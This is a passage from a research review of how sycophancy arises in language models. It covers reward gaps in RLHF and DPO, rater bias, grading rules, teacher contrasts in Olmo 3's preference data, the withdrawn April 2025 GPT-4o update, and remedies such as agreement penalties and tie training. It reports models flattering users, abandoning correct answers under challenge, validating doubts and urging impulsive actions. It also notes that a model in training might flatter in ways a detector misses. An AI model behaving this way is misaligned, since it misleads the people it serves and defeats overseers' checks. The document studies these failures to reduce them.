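The regression also doesn't separate deserved agreement from flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did so with a language-model grader that judged whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. They applied it to Anthropic-HH, to votes from Chatbot Arena (a public site where users compare two models' answers) and to Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons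 in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | Anthropic-HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

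Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the claim that raters generally reward flattery. That conclusion is fair for Community Alignment but less so for Chatbot Arena, where the margin was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Unlike the regression, these margins don't hold other qualities constant, so some of the difference may come from warmth or detail. They also note that if most users in a dataset are right, raters will rightly prefer answers that agree with them, and the model may learn that agreement itself earns reward.

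Sharma and colleagues tested undeserved agreement more directly with 266 misconceptions. For each misconception, they generated 4,096 agreeing answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so the flattery they tested was unusually persuasive. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored these answers above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

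Optimizing answers against this reward model had mixed effects. The language model repeated users' mistakes less often when the researchers kept the best of up to 32 samples, but more often as Claude 2's reinforcement learning progressed.

### From a reward gap to more agreement

Whether a reward increases agreement depends on how it scores the answers that a model already gives, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show. Take a prompt in which the user is wrong, and suppose every answer either agrees or corrects. Let $p$ be the starting model's rate of agreement, $m_1$ the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the same average over its correcting ones. In the exact solution, the new rate is

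$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0},\qquad\text{and}\qquad p'-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore grows exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, and the same holds for DPO's implicit reward.

Suppose the model agrees 30 per cent of the time, and agreeing answers earn a reward of 1.0 and correcting ones 0.5. With $\beta=0.5$, $m_1$ is $e^2\approx7.39$ and $m_0$ is $e\approx2.72$. The new agreement rate is $2.22/(2.22+1.90)$, or about 0.54. When $\beta$ is large, the shift is approximately $p(1-p)$ times the average reward gap, divided by $\beta$. That gives 0.21 here, close to the exact shift of 0.24.

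The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half and almost zero when the model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user says, is effectively safe from amplification. With the same rewards, however, the protection depends on $\beta$:

| Agreement before training | After, $\beta=0.5$ | After, $\beta=0.1$ |
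|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 99% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A model that is already certain barely changes at $\beta=0.5$, but at $\beta=0.1$, a model that almost never agreed with mistaken users ends up agreeing with them most of the time. In practice, the latter model might rarely produce an agreeing answer for training to reward, which would slow the change.

In each column, the log-odds of agreement rise by the same amount whatever the starting rate (1 at $\beta=0.5$ and 5 at $\beta=0.1$). By the test used for other biases, this is amplification by the labels, not entrenchment. Entrenchment could still add to the rise, for instance through squeezing, if agreement is already the most likely reply.

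Stronger optimization, meaning a smaller $\beta$, can also change whether agreement rises or falls, because $\exp(r/\beta)$ gives great weight to rare, very high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with users in 30 per cent of its answers and corrects them in the rest. Every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while 90 per cent of corrections get 0 and the best 10 per cent get 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at $\beta=2$ it rises to 34 per cent of answers. At $\beta=0.5$ the best corrections dominate, and agreement falls to 7 per cent. If flattering answers got the rare high rewards instead, stronger optimization could make a model sycophantic even though corrections had the higher average reward.

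### How labels create the gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one show which kind raters value more. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure labeller bias by the average, over such mixed pairs, of the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer:

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ agrees with the user and $y_0$ corrects them. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, $B$ equals the average reward gap. The gap of 0.5 in the example would arise if raters chose the agreeing answer 62 per cent of the time.

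The learned reward can favour correction even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time on nine tenths of the mixed pairs, but only 1 per cent of the time on the rest, where that answer is outrageous. Agreement wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, yet $B$ is about −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction on average. This happens because raters' strong preference against outrageous agreement on a few pairs outweighs their mild preference for agreement on the others.

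Unlike a political or cultural lean, this bias depends on the prompt. Raters could favour responses that agree with the user, whether the user supports a policy or opposes it. Balancing a dataset between the two sides would not remove the bias, so a reward model could still learn to score agreement highly.

Raters may reward agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Chatbot Arena works this way, and its large margin for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But its overall margin was smaller than Anthropic-HH's, and the datasets differ in many other ways. A direct test would have both the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters label the same pairs of answers.

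### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap on questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with the model told to support the user and 64 with it told to correct the user. They scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first reply.

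On most prompts, then, answers that corrected the user earned the higher reward. The instructions may also have changed the answers' style, for example by making agreement sound more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some questions had no factual answer, such as a published example in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The tilt correctly predicted the effect of best-of-N selection, which samples $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger $N$ made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the other prompts. Some match was likely because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But the test still shows that a gap measured on answers written to instructions carries over to answers that another model gives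 without those instructions.

Training gave a result in the same direction. A Llama-3 model tuned with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT model it came from. This result comes from a single pair of models, and the theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, neither of which exists in practice.

### When another model writes the grading rules

When a language model labels the answers, its instructions can also introduce a reward for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate [users'] views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

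For each of 20 values, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO under rules that emphasized the value, and again under rules that favoured its opposite. They then measured how often the models agreed inappropriately by failing to challenge a claim that needed correction. After 1,000 steps, this rate averaged 39.9 per cent with emphasis, 36.9 per cent with the opposite rules and 37.9 per cent under a neutral judge. The rate was higher with emphasis than with the opposite rules for all 20 values, and the average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end.

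This is good evidence that grading rules can cause sycophancy, but the effect was small even though the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to show it. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the new model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

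The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, while user ratings score agreement 1.0 higher than corrections. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two, agreement earns more reward once user ratings make up more than a third of the weight. The ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in that case.

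The checks before release had a similar weakness. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

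The episode is the best-known case of apparent amplification in a deployed model, but it doesn't establish the cause, because OpenAI published no comparison of models trained with and without the user ratings. OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related effect without any further training. When they put a short profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

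### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If a reward gap causes the growth in agreement, developers could subtract the gap. Shapira and colleagues propose a corrected reward for prompts in which the user is wrong:

$$r_{\mathrm{corr}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,A(x,y),\qquad \lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty divides $m_1$ by $\exp(\lambda/\beta)$, which makes it equal to $m_0$. In the worked example, $\lambda$ is $0.5\log(e^2/e)=0.5$, so agreement stays at 30 per cent instead of rising to 54. Among all models that agree no more than the starting model did, the result is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained model. It leaves the relative probabilities of different agreeing answers unchanged, and likewise those of different corrections.

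The method only prevents an increase in sycophancy, so a model that began by agreeing with 30 per cent of mistaken users would still do so. It also requires developers to know which users are mistaken, since a penalty on every prompt would discourage agreement with people who are right. Setting $\lambda$ separately for each prompt is impractical at scale, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single average value, which would be too high for some prompts and too low for others. Developers must also build the detector $A$, but agreement is often implicit, and a model in training could learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

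Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this correction. The nearest evidence comes from *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe to find markers of sycophancy inside a reward model and then penalized them. Optimizing against the adjusted reward made several open models less sycophantic. It is unknown whether the minimal penalty would preserve more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

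### Training on ties

Another remedy changes the data. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study how DPO learns to rely on features that should not matter, such as length or agreement. They use a simplified model in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. At the first training step every pair has the same weight, so the model learns any feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, whether or not it influenced the raters. If margins stay small, the changes in the feature weights, $\Delta\theta$, settle where

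$$\Sigma\,\Delta\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference in features between chosen and rejected answers, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how those differences vary together. An irrelevant feature can gain weight because chosen answers have more of it, or because it is correlated with a feature that does matter. Moya and colleagues prove that the irrelevant feature's weight is generally not zero, even with unlimited data from the same source.

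There is an exception when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and respond only to relevant features, with true weights $u$. Then $\mu$ is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\Sigma u$ and the solution is $u/\beta$, which is zero for every irrelevant feature because the two effects cancel. So the theorem does not show that perfect labels must produce sycophancy. But real labels are imperfect, and training often stops before such effects have cancelled.

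Tie training adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant features, and labels each pair at random or in both directions. If a tie has margin $m$, its average loss over the two labels is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest at $m=0$. At a margin of 1, the label that contradicts the model has a weight of 0.73 and the one that agrees with it has a weight of 0.27, so the net effect is to shrink the margin. The two answers are equally good, so the model can only shrink the margin by relying less on what distinguishes them.

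Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, describe a test in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the better hotel. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number almost always pointed to the same hotel. The model's accuracy, in per cent, depended on whether that correlation held during testing:

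| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With 30% ties, small irrelevant differences | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With 30% ties, large irrelevant differences | 92 | 83 | 87 |

In a related experiment, a small neural network's accuracy under reversed correlations stayed near 25 per cent as its training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary pairs, but reached about 70 per cent when ties made up a quarter of a 32,000-pair set.

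Some ties help more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first train a model on ordinary pairs and then select the ties to which it gives the largest margins, positive or negative, because a margin of zero leaves nothing to correct. On a version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, accuracy was 92.1 per cent with 500 selected ties and 74.6 per cent with 500 random ones. In a second task, the model had to prefer safe answers after training on data in which safe answers usually contained more emojis. With the emoji pattern reversed, accuracy was 68.4 per cent with selected ties and 59.3 per cent with random ones.

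None of these experiments measured sycophancy. A developer could try to weaken a reward for agreement by training on ties, which are pairs of answers labelled as equally good. If a user correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the answers "You're right, it is Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are equally good, but only the first expresses agreement. It is not known whether a model trained on such ties would also correct a user who says Sydney. If labellers wrongly marked a flattering answer and a correction as a tie, training on it would weaken the reward for correcting the user, though it would not push the model to prefer flattery.

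The effect of training on ties also depends on the loss function, because a loss that gives hard pairs less weight shrinks the margin less strongly. FocalPO at its usual setting would keep most of this shrinking effect, but at the larger values of $\gamma$ that make evenly split votes unstable, training on ties could widen a small margin instead.

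## How sycophancy arises from data that shows none

Raters who reward agreement can make a model sycophantic, but a model can also be sycophantic without them. Some models side with users before any preference training. In one well-documented pipeline, preference training more than doubled how often a model abandoned correct answers, even though the chosen answers in the data agreed with users no more than the rejected ones.

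### Sycophancy in base models

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models a short biography of a user followed by a question with two possible answers. In one example, a language researcher called Alice says she disagrees that most recent work on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track, and the model has to say whether it agrees with that claim. Anthropic's larger models sided with the user more often. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and the tendency appeared even in the base models, which had zero steps.

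In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) found this startling, because nothing in the prompt indicates to a base model that the assistant shares Alice's opinions. But on the same questions about language research, OpenAI's base models sided with the user only slightly more than half the time, at 53.7 per cent for one large model and 53.5 per cent for a newer one, and size made no clear difference. A reader with access to the GPT-4 base model reported 56.7 per cent. Two tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were strongly sycophantic. Only the second had gone through reinforcement learning, so supervised training on selected answers can apparently be enough to produce sycophancy.

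The gap might have come from a difference in prompts. Perez and colleagues began the assistant's reply with "I believe the best answer is", which the first OpenAI tests left out. Adding those words raised one model's rate from 53.7 to 56.7 per cent and lowered another's from 53.5 to 52.6, so their absence doesn't explain the gap. Counting the questions on which the user's view was more likely, instead of averaging its probability, also made little difference. Another reader suggested that Anthropic's "base" models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez said they had not. The two companies' pretraining data may differ in some relevant way, but nobody has tested this.

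Results for newer base models fall between these. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three of Perez and colleagues' question sets on the base models behind SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, three chat models with published training checkpoints. All three sided with the user 71 to 72 per cent of the time. Another model judged the written replies, and the researchers dropped those without a clear position. Base models often write malformed replies, so these rates describe only the questions on which they took a side.

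### Deferring to a claim and giving way to a challenge

A user can state a view before the model answers or object afterwards. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models' responses to these two kinds of pressure develop differently during training. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions and measured both how far a user's claim shifted the model and whether its answer changed.

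For a question the model answers correctly, let $p_0$ be its probabilities without any claim and $p$ its probabilities after the user suggests a wrong answer $x$. With $a$ for the model's own answer, they define

$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}-\log\frac{p(a)}{p(x)}$$

The answer can change to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose the push is 1. A model that initially gives its own answer 45 per cent probability and the suggested one 30 per cent has a gap of 0.41, so it ends up preferring the suggestion. If it starts at 80 and 10 per cent, the gap is 2.08 and the same push doesn't change its answer. Tuning made the typical gap between a model's first and second choices two to twenty times as large. A tuned model can therefore change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

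Every base model already moved towards claims in the prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as usually wrong. But much of the effect came from repetition alone. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor endorsing B.

When challenged with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models abandoned at most 20 per cent of their correct answers at nearly every level of certainty. The released chat models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they were unsure of and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they were most certain of. The tuned models gave way more often when the reply named a wrong answer. "I think the answer is B" changed 61 to 100 per cent of their correct answers when it came as a reply, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when it came before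 the question.

This separation explains some of the earlier disagreement, since Perez and colleagues measured the first kind of pressure and many later studies measured the second. It doesn't explain why two companies' base models differed on the same questions.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages and found that models usually began yielding to challenges before post-training. They scripted the model's first answer, a verdict on whether an action was wrong or acceptable, and then had the user disagree. They subtracted the reversal rate after a neutral remark to account for answers that change without pressure. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, stating the opposite view raised the chance of a reversal by 24 percentage points at first, and by 59 within 2,000 steps of midtraining, the stage when instruction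 data was first added. In another model, Apertus, the effect stayed small until supervised fine-tuning.

The study doesn't directly contradict Yao and colleagues, because a model may give up a planted moral verdict more easily than its own factual answer. But the study does suggest why recent base models could be more sycophantic than OpenAI's older ones. If developers include conversations between users and assistants in midtraining, the resulting "base" model has already been trained on how assistants respond to users.

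Format also determines which base models researchers can test. Yao and colleagues ran every model with and without a chat template, the markup that separates a user's turns from the assistant's, and found that the template neither created nor removed the behaviour. But OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so they left it out of that test. Huang and Cai used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels for their main results because early Olmo 3 checkpoints failed a comprehension check with the template.

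### The two-turn test on Olmo 3

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced the second kind of sycophancy to a particular set of preference pairs. Their test has two turns:

1. The user asks a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and the model answers.
2. The user challenges the answer without naming another, for example with "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again", and the model answers again.

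The researchers used 1,000 questions that all 49 models answered correctly at first, and 11 challenges of varying force. A model's sycophancy rate is the share of its answers after a challenge that are wrong. Because every model starts from the same correct answers, differences in knowledge cannot directly change the score. But the questions are fairly easy, which should make the correct answers easier to defend.

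For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that answers directly, the rate rose from 12 per cent after SFT to 32 per cent after DPO and 33 per cent after RLVR.

About half of the DPO pairs came from delta learning, Olmo 3's method of pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters, wrote every rejected one. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. DPO from the same SFT model gave a rate of 21 per cent with only the judged pairs, and a higher rate with only the delta-learning pairs than with the full dataset.

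The strong Qwen teacher gave way in 13.6 per cent of test cases and the weak one in 0.6 per cent.

### What a student learns from two teachers

If one teacher, $C$, writes every chosen answer and another, $R$, writes every rejected answer, the labels record only which teacher wrote which answer. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the teachers' probabilities of writing answer $y$. Given two answers, one from each teacher, Bayes' rule gives the odds that $y_1$ is the chosen one:

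$$\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2)}{P(y_2\succ y_1)}=\frac{p_C(y_1)/p_R(y_1)}{p_C(y_2)/p_R(y_2)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward $\log\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. Putting that reward into the exact solution for preference training gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The student becomes more likely to do whatever the chosen teacher does more often than the rejected one, whether or not this improves the answer. It can also become more extreme than either teacher. The odds of giving way are about 26 times as high for the strong Qwen model as for the weak one. If this ratio carried over fully to the student with $\beta=1$, a rate of 12.5 per cent would rise to 79 per cent. If the teachers were swapped, the same starting rate would fall to 0.5 per cent.

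These figures illustrate only the direction of the effect, because the formula describes prompts in the training data, which hardly ever include challenges to a correct answer. The student would have to generalize from how the teachers differ on other requests to how they respond to a challenge.

To test whether this happens, Blank and colleagues had nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families answer the delta-learning prompts. They then trained 15 new students, each on the answers of two teachers from the same family. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, explained about three quarters of the variance in the students' rates ($R^2=0.76$).

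The most informative comparisons reverse the roles of the same two teachers. All figures are sycophancy rates in per cent, and the student began at 12.5:

| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6) | Qwen3-32B (13.6) | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3) | Qwen3-4B (6.7) | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7) | Qwen3-14B (5.3) | 6.6 |
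| OLMo-2-7B (46.4) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1) | 17.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4) | 11.9 |

The first two rows show the original Olmo 3 teachers and their reversal. The study's main text gives 35 per cent instead of 38.1 for the original order, but both figures are far above 0.6.

The Qwen3-14B and 4B rows don't fit the explanation. The 14B teacher was slightly less sycophantic than the 4B one, yet choosing its answers doubled the student's sycophancy rate, and rejecting them halved it. Model size, or something that comes with it, seems to matter here. Across all the student models in the detailed results, the log-ratio of the teachers' parameter counts predicts the students' rates about as well as the log-ratio of the teachers' sycophancy does, with an $R^2$ of roughly 0.8. The OLMo-2 rows support the original explanation, because the smaller teacher was more sycophantic and choosing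 its answers made the student more sycophantic.

The experiments therefore give strong evidence that the contrast between teachers causes the change, but weaker evidence that their difference in sycophancy is responsible. Students may also learn some broader difference between strong and weak models, such as readiness to revise an answer. Testing pairs of equally large teachers with very different sycophancy rates would help separate these explanations.

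### What the reversal means for entrenchment

Both students started from the same SFT model and trained on the same prompts and answers, but with the preference labels reversed. One then gave way far more often than before, and the other almost never did. The direction depended on which teacher's answers were chosen, so DPO did not simply strengthen the student's existing habit. In the terms used for other biases, this looks like amplification by the labels, even though no labeller had to prefer agreement.

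The prior may still have had some influence. The SFT model resisted the user in 88 per cent of cases, and the log-odds of giving way fell by about 3.2 with the reversed labels but rose by only about 1.5 with the original ones. Entrenchment would produce a larger shift towards the existing lean, though here that lean was towards resisting the user. These figures are a poor measure of how the model's probabilities moved, because they come from rates averaged over many questions, with the model always giving its most likely answer. One direction may also be easier to learn than the other.

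The reversed student could still be misled, despite the 0.6 per cent figure. It gave way 82 per cent of the time when the challenge named a specific wrong answer. It also scored 39 per cent on the full MMLU test, against the SFT model's 56 per cent, partly because it often ran out of space before stating an answer. The student may have learned the weak teacher's tendency to repeat itself under a vague challenge.

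Huang and Cai's results also suggest that a model doesn't simply inherit its sycophancy from its base model. They tested how well an earlier checkpoint predicts which questions a finished model yields on, after allowing for how the checkpoint answers without pressure. For six finished models built from four shared bases, using the base as the predictor removed at most 15 per cent of the remaining prediction error when the user stated an opposing view. Using the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85 to 98 per cent. Two models can thus yield about equally often but on different questions, depending on how developers tuned them. The base predicted much better for some models that went straight to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

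### Searching the pairs for sycophancy

Blank and colleagues then searched the Olmo 3 preference data for the sycophancy. Only 4 per cent of the about 260,000 pairs contained conversations of more than one turn. Among these, a keyword search followed by a model's review found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. The user was typically asking the model to add something it had missed, and in all 11 both the chosen and the rejected answer complied.

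They also tested for subtler agreement by having Claude Sonnet 5 score how strongly each answer endorsed the user's position, without knowing which answer was chosen. It found agreement in 5.9 per cent of chosen answers and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a claim, that answer was chosen 87.3 per cent of the time if the claim was true and 10.6 per cent if it was false. The labels therefore rewarded agreement when the user was right and penalized it when the user was wrong, as a developer would want.

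A few unusual pairs could still have done the damage without looking sycophantic. To find them, the researchers used a method that compares internal activations:

1. Record how the network's activations on the test questions changed between the SFT and DPO models.
2. For each training pair, calculate the difference between the SFT model's activations on the chosen answer and on the rejected one.
3. Remove the pairs whose difference points most nearly in the same direction as the change from the first step.

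Removing 60,000 pairs in this way did not reduce sycophancy, although in earlier work removing 30,000 had eliminated 63 per cent of a different unwanted behaviour. A second method scored pairs by how much they favour the answers a model would give if told to yield to social pressure. Sycophancy rose less than 3 percentage points more after training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs than after training on 25,000 random ones. With Olmo 3's own settings, the two subsets gave the same result.

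Either method could have missed the important pairs. Training on random samples of the delta-learning pairs gives better evidence that the signal is spread throughout the data. The rate rose gradually, from 14 per cent with 10,000 pairs to 18 with 20,000, 27 with 50,000 and 31 with 75,000. The last figure almost matches that of the official DPO model, which had more than three times as much data. Because many different subsets produce the same behaviour, removing any moderate number of pairs is unlikely to help.

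Yang and colleagues found possible evidence of the signal in the models' activations. They extracted a direction that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing. Adding it made answers more sycophantic, though only very slightly for Olmo 3. In all three model families, chosen answers scored higher along this direction on average than rejected ones. But the texts that scored highest tended to contain cheerful words and named people, so the direction may partly measure warmth.

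### Other losses and imitation

The effect is not peculiar to DPO. Blank and colleagues trained the same SFT model on the full preference dataset with six other losses that use both good and bad answers. Among them were SimPO, which has no reference model, IPO, which asks for a fixed gain on each pair, and KTO, which treats each answer separately as good or bad. The sycophancy rates were, in per cent:

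| Training after SFT | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Further SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3 |
| DPO | 31.6 |
| APO-Zero | 32.4 |
| KTO | 33.6 |
| SimPO | 39.2 |
| IPO | 42.4 |
| ORPO | 44.1 |
| APO-Down | 44.5 |

The APO-Down figure is unreliable because that model gave no readable answer in almost half of the second turns. The IPO model gave none in 27 per cent of them.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, even with a learning rate five times as high. This fits the formula for two teachers. SFT only moves the student towards the teachers that wrote the chosen answers, whereas a contrastive loss also moves it away from those that wrote the rejected ones, so it can end up beyond both. The student trained on the original Qwen pairs gave in to the user nearly three times as often as its more sycophantic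 teacher.

The same comparison limits how much of the increase squeezing could explain. Making rejected answers less likely can concentrate probability on the student's most likely reply. But the SFT model usually kept its answer when challenged, so strengthening its most likely reply would have made the student less sycophantic.

### Tülu 3 and tests that show less effect

DPO slightly reduced sycophancy in Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1. On Blank and colleagues' test, the rate was 11.4 per cent after SFT, 7.0 per cent after DPO and 5.3 per cent after RLVR. The preference pairs came from many models' answers, which a judge had labelled. When the researchers kept the same SFT model and prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, DPO raised the rate to 27.0 per cent. This is good evidence that DPO's effect on sycophancy depends on which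 models supply the answers.

Yao and colleagues also found that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to give way when a user challenged it without giving a reason. Yang and colleagues found the same on SycEval, a benchmark in which the user rebuts correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasing force, eventually citing sources. DPO lowered the rate at which Tülu 3 gave way on this benchmark from 50.9 to 45.1 per cent. On opinion questions, however, DPO raised the rate at which it sided with the user from 84.8 to 92.0 per cent.

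For Olmo 3, the measured size of DPO's effect varies much more between tests. On SycEval, sycophancy rose by only 3.3 percentage points, from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent. Yang and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks and found that preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. They conclude that most sycophancy is already present by the end of SFT.

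Detailed results from Blank and colleagues help reconcile these findings. In a separate set of challenges, the user named a wrong answer, as in "No, the answer is B. Correct yourself immediately." The Olmo 3 SFT model already gave in to these 97.5 per cent of the time, which left DPO little room to increase sycophancy, and the DPO model gave in 96.7 per cent of the time. DPO had an effect only when the user offered no alternative, which is milder pressure than SycEval's rebuttals. Preference training is therefore secondary for Olmo 3 under strong pressure, but it produces a large change under weak pressure.

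SFT may also pass on sycophancy from the models that wrote its examples. Olmo 3's SFT exposed it to about 17 times as many examples as its preference training did, and the texts that scored highest on Yang and colleagues' sycophancy direction came from SFT datasets. They point out that other models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote many of these examples. A model can therefore pick up the effects of another model's preference training before its own begins.

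### Matching the teachers

Blank and colleagues recommend drawing chosen and rejected answers from models with similar sycophancy rates. They suggest letting a judge select answers from a large pool of models, as Tülu 3's developers did, so that no single sycophantic teacher supplies all the chosen answers.

Their results suggest that this helps but may not be enough. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B had nearly equal sycophancy rates, but the student that learned to prefer the larger model's answers still went from 12.5 to 24.5 per cent. The judged part of the Olmo 3 data came from a varied pool and still raised the rate to 21.1 per cent, possibly because stronger models win more comparisons and also tend to be more sycophantic. Choosing a less sycophantic teacher can lower the rate further, but in these experiments the largest drops came from preferring a much weaker model's answers. A developer would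 do better with a teacher that is both capable and hard to sway, and by checking a trial student before training on the full dataset.

All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from two training pipelines. They were tested on one kind of question, with instructions to reply concisely. The published error margins account for the number of test conversations but not for variation between repeated training runs. Larger models might respond differently to a challenge, especially if they can reason before answering again.

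### Measurements of newer assistants

Published results for the strongest models are harder to interpret because they seldom separate the stages of training. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 was also slightly more likely to be excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, so some of the drop in sycophancy may reflect a general shift in tone.

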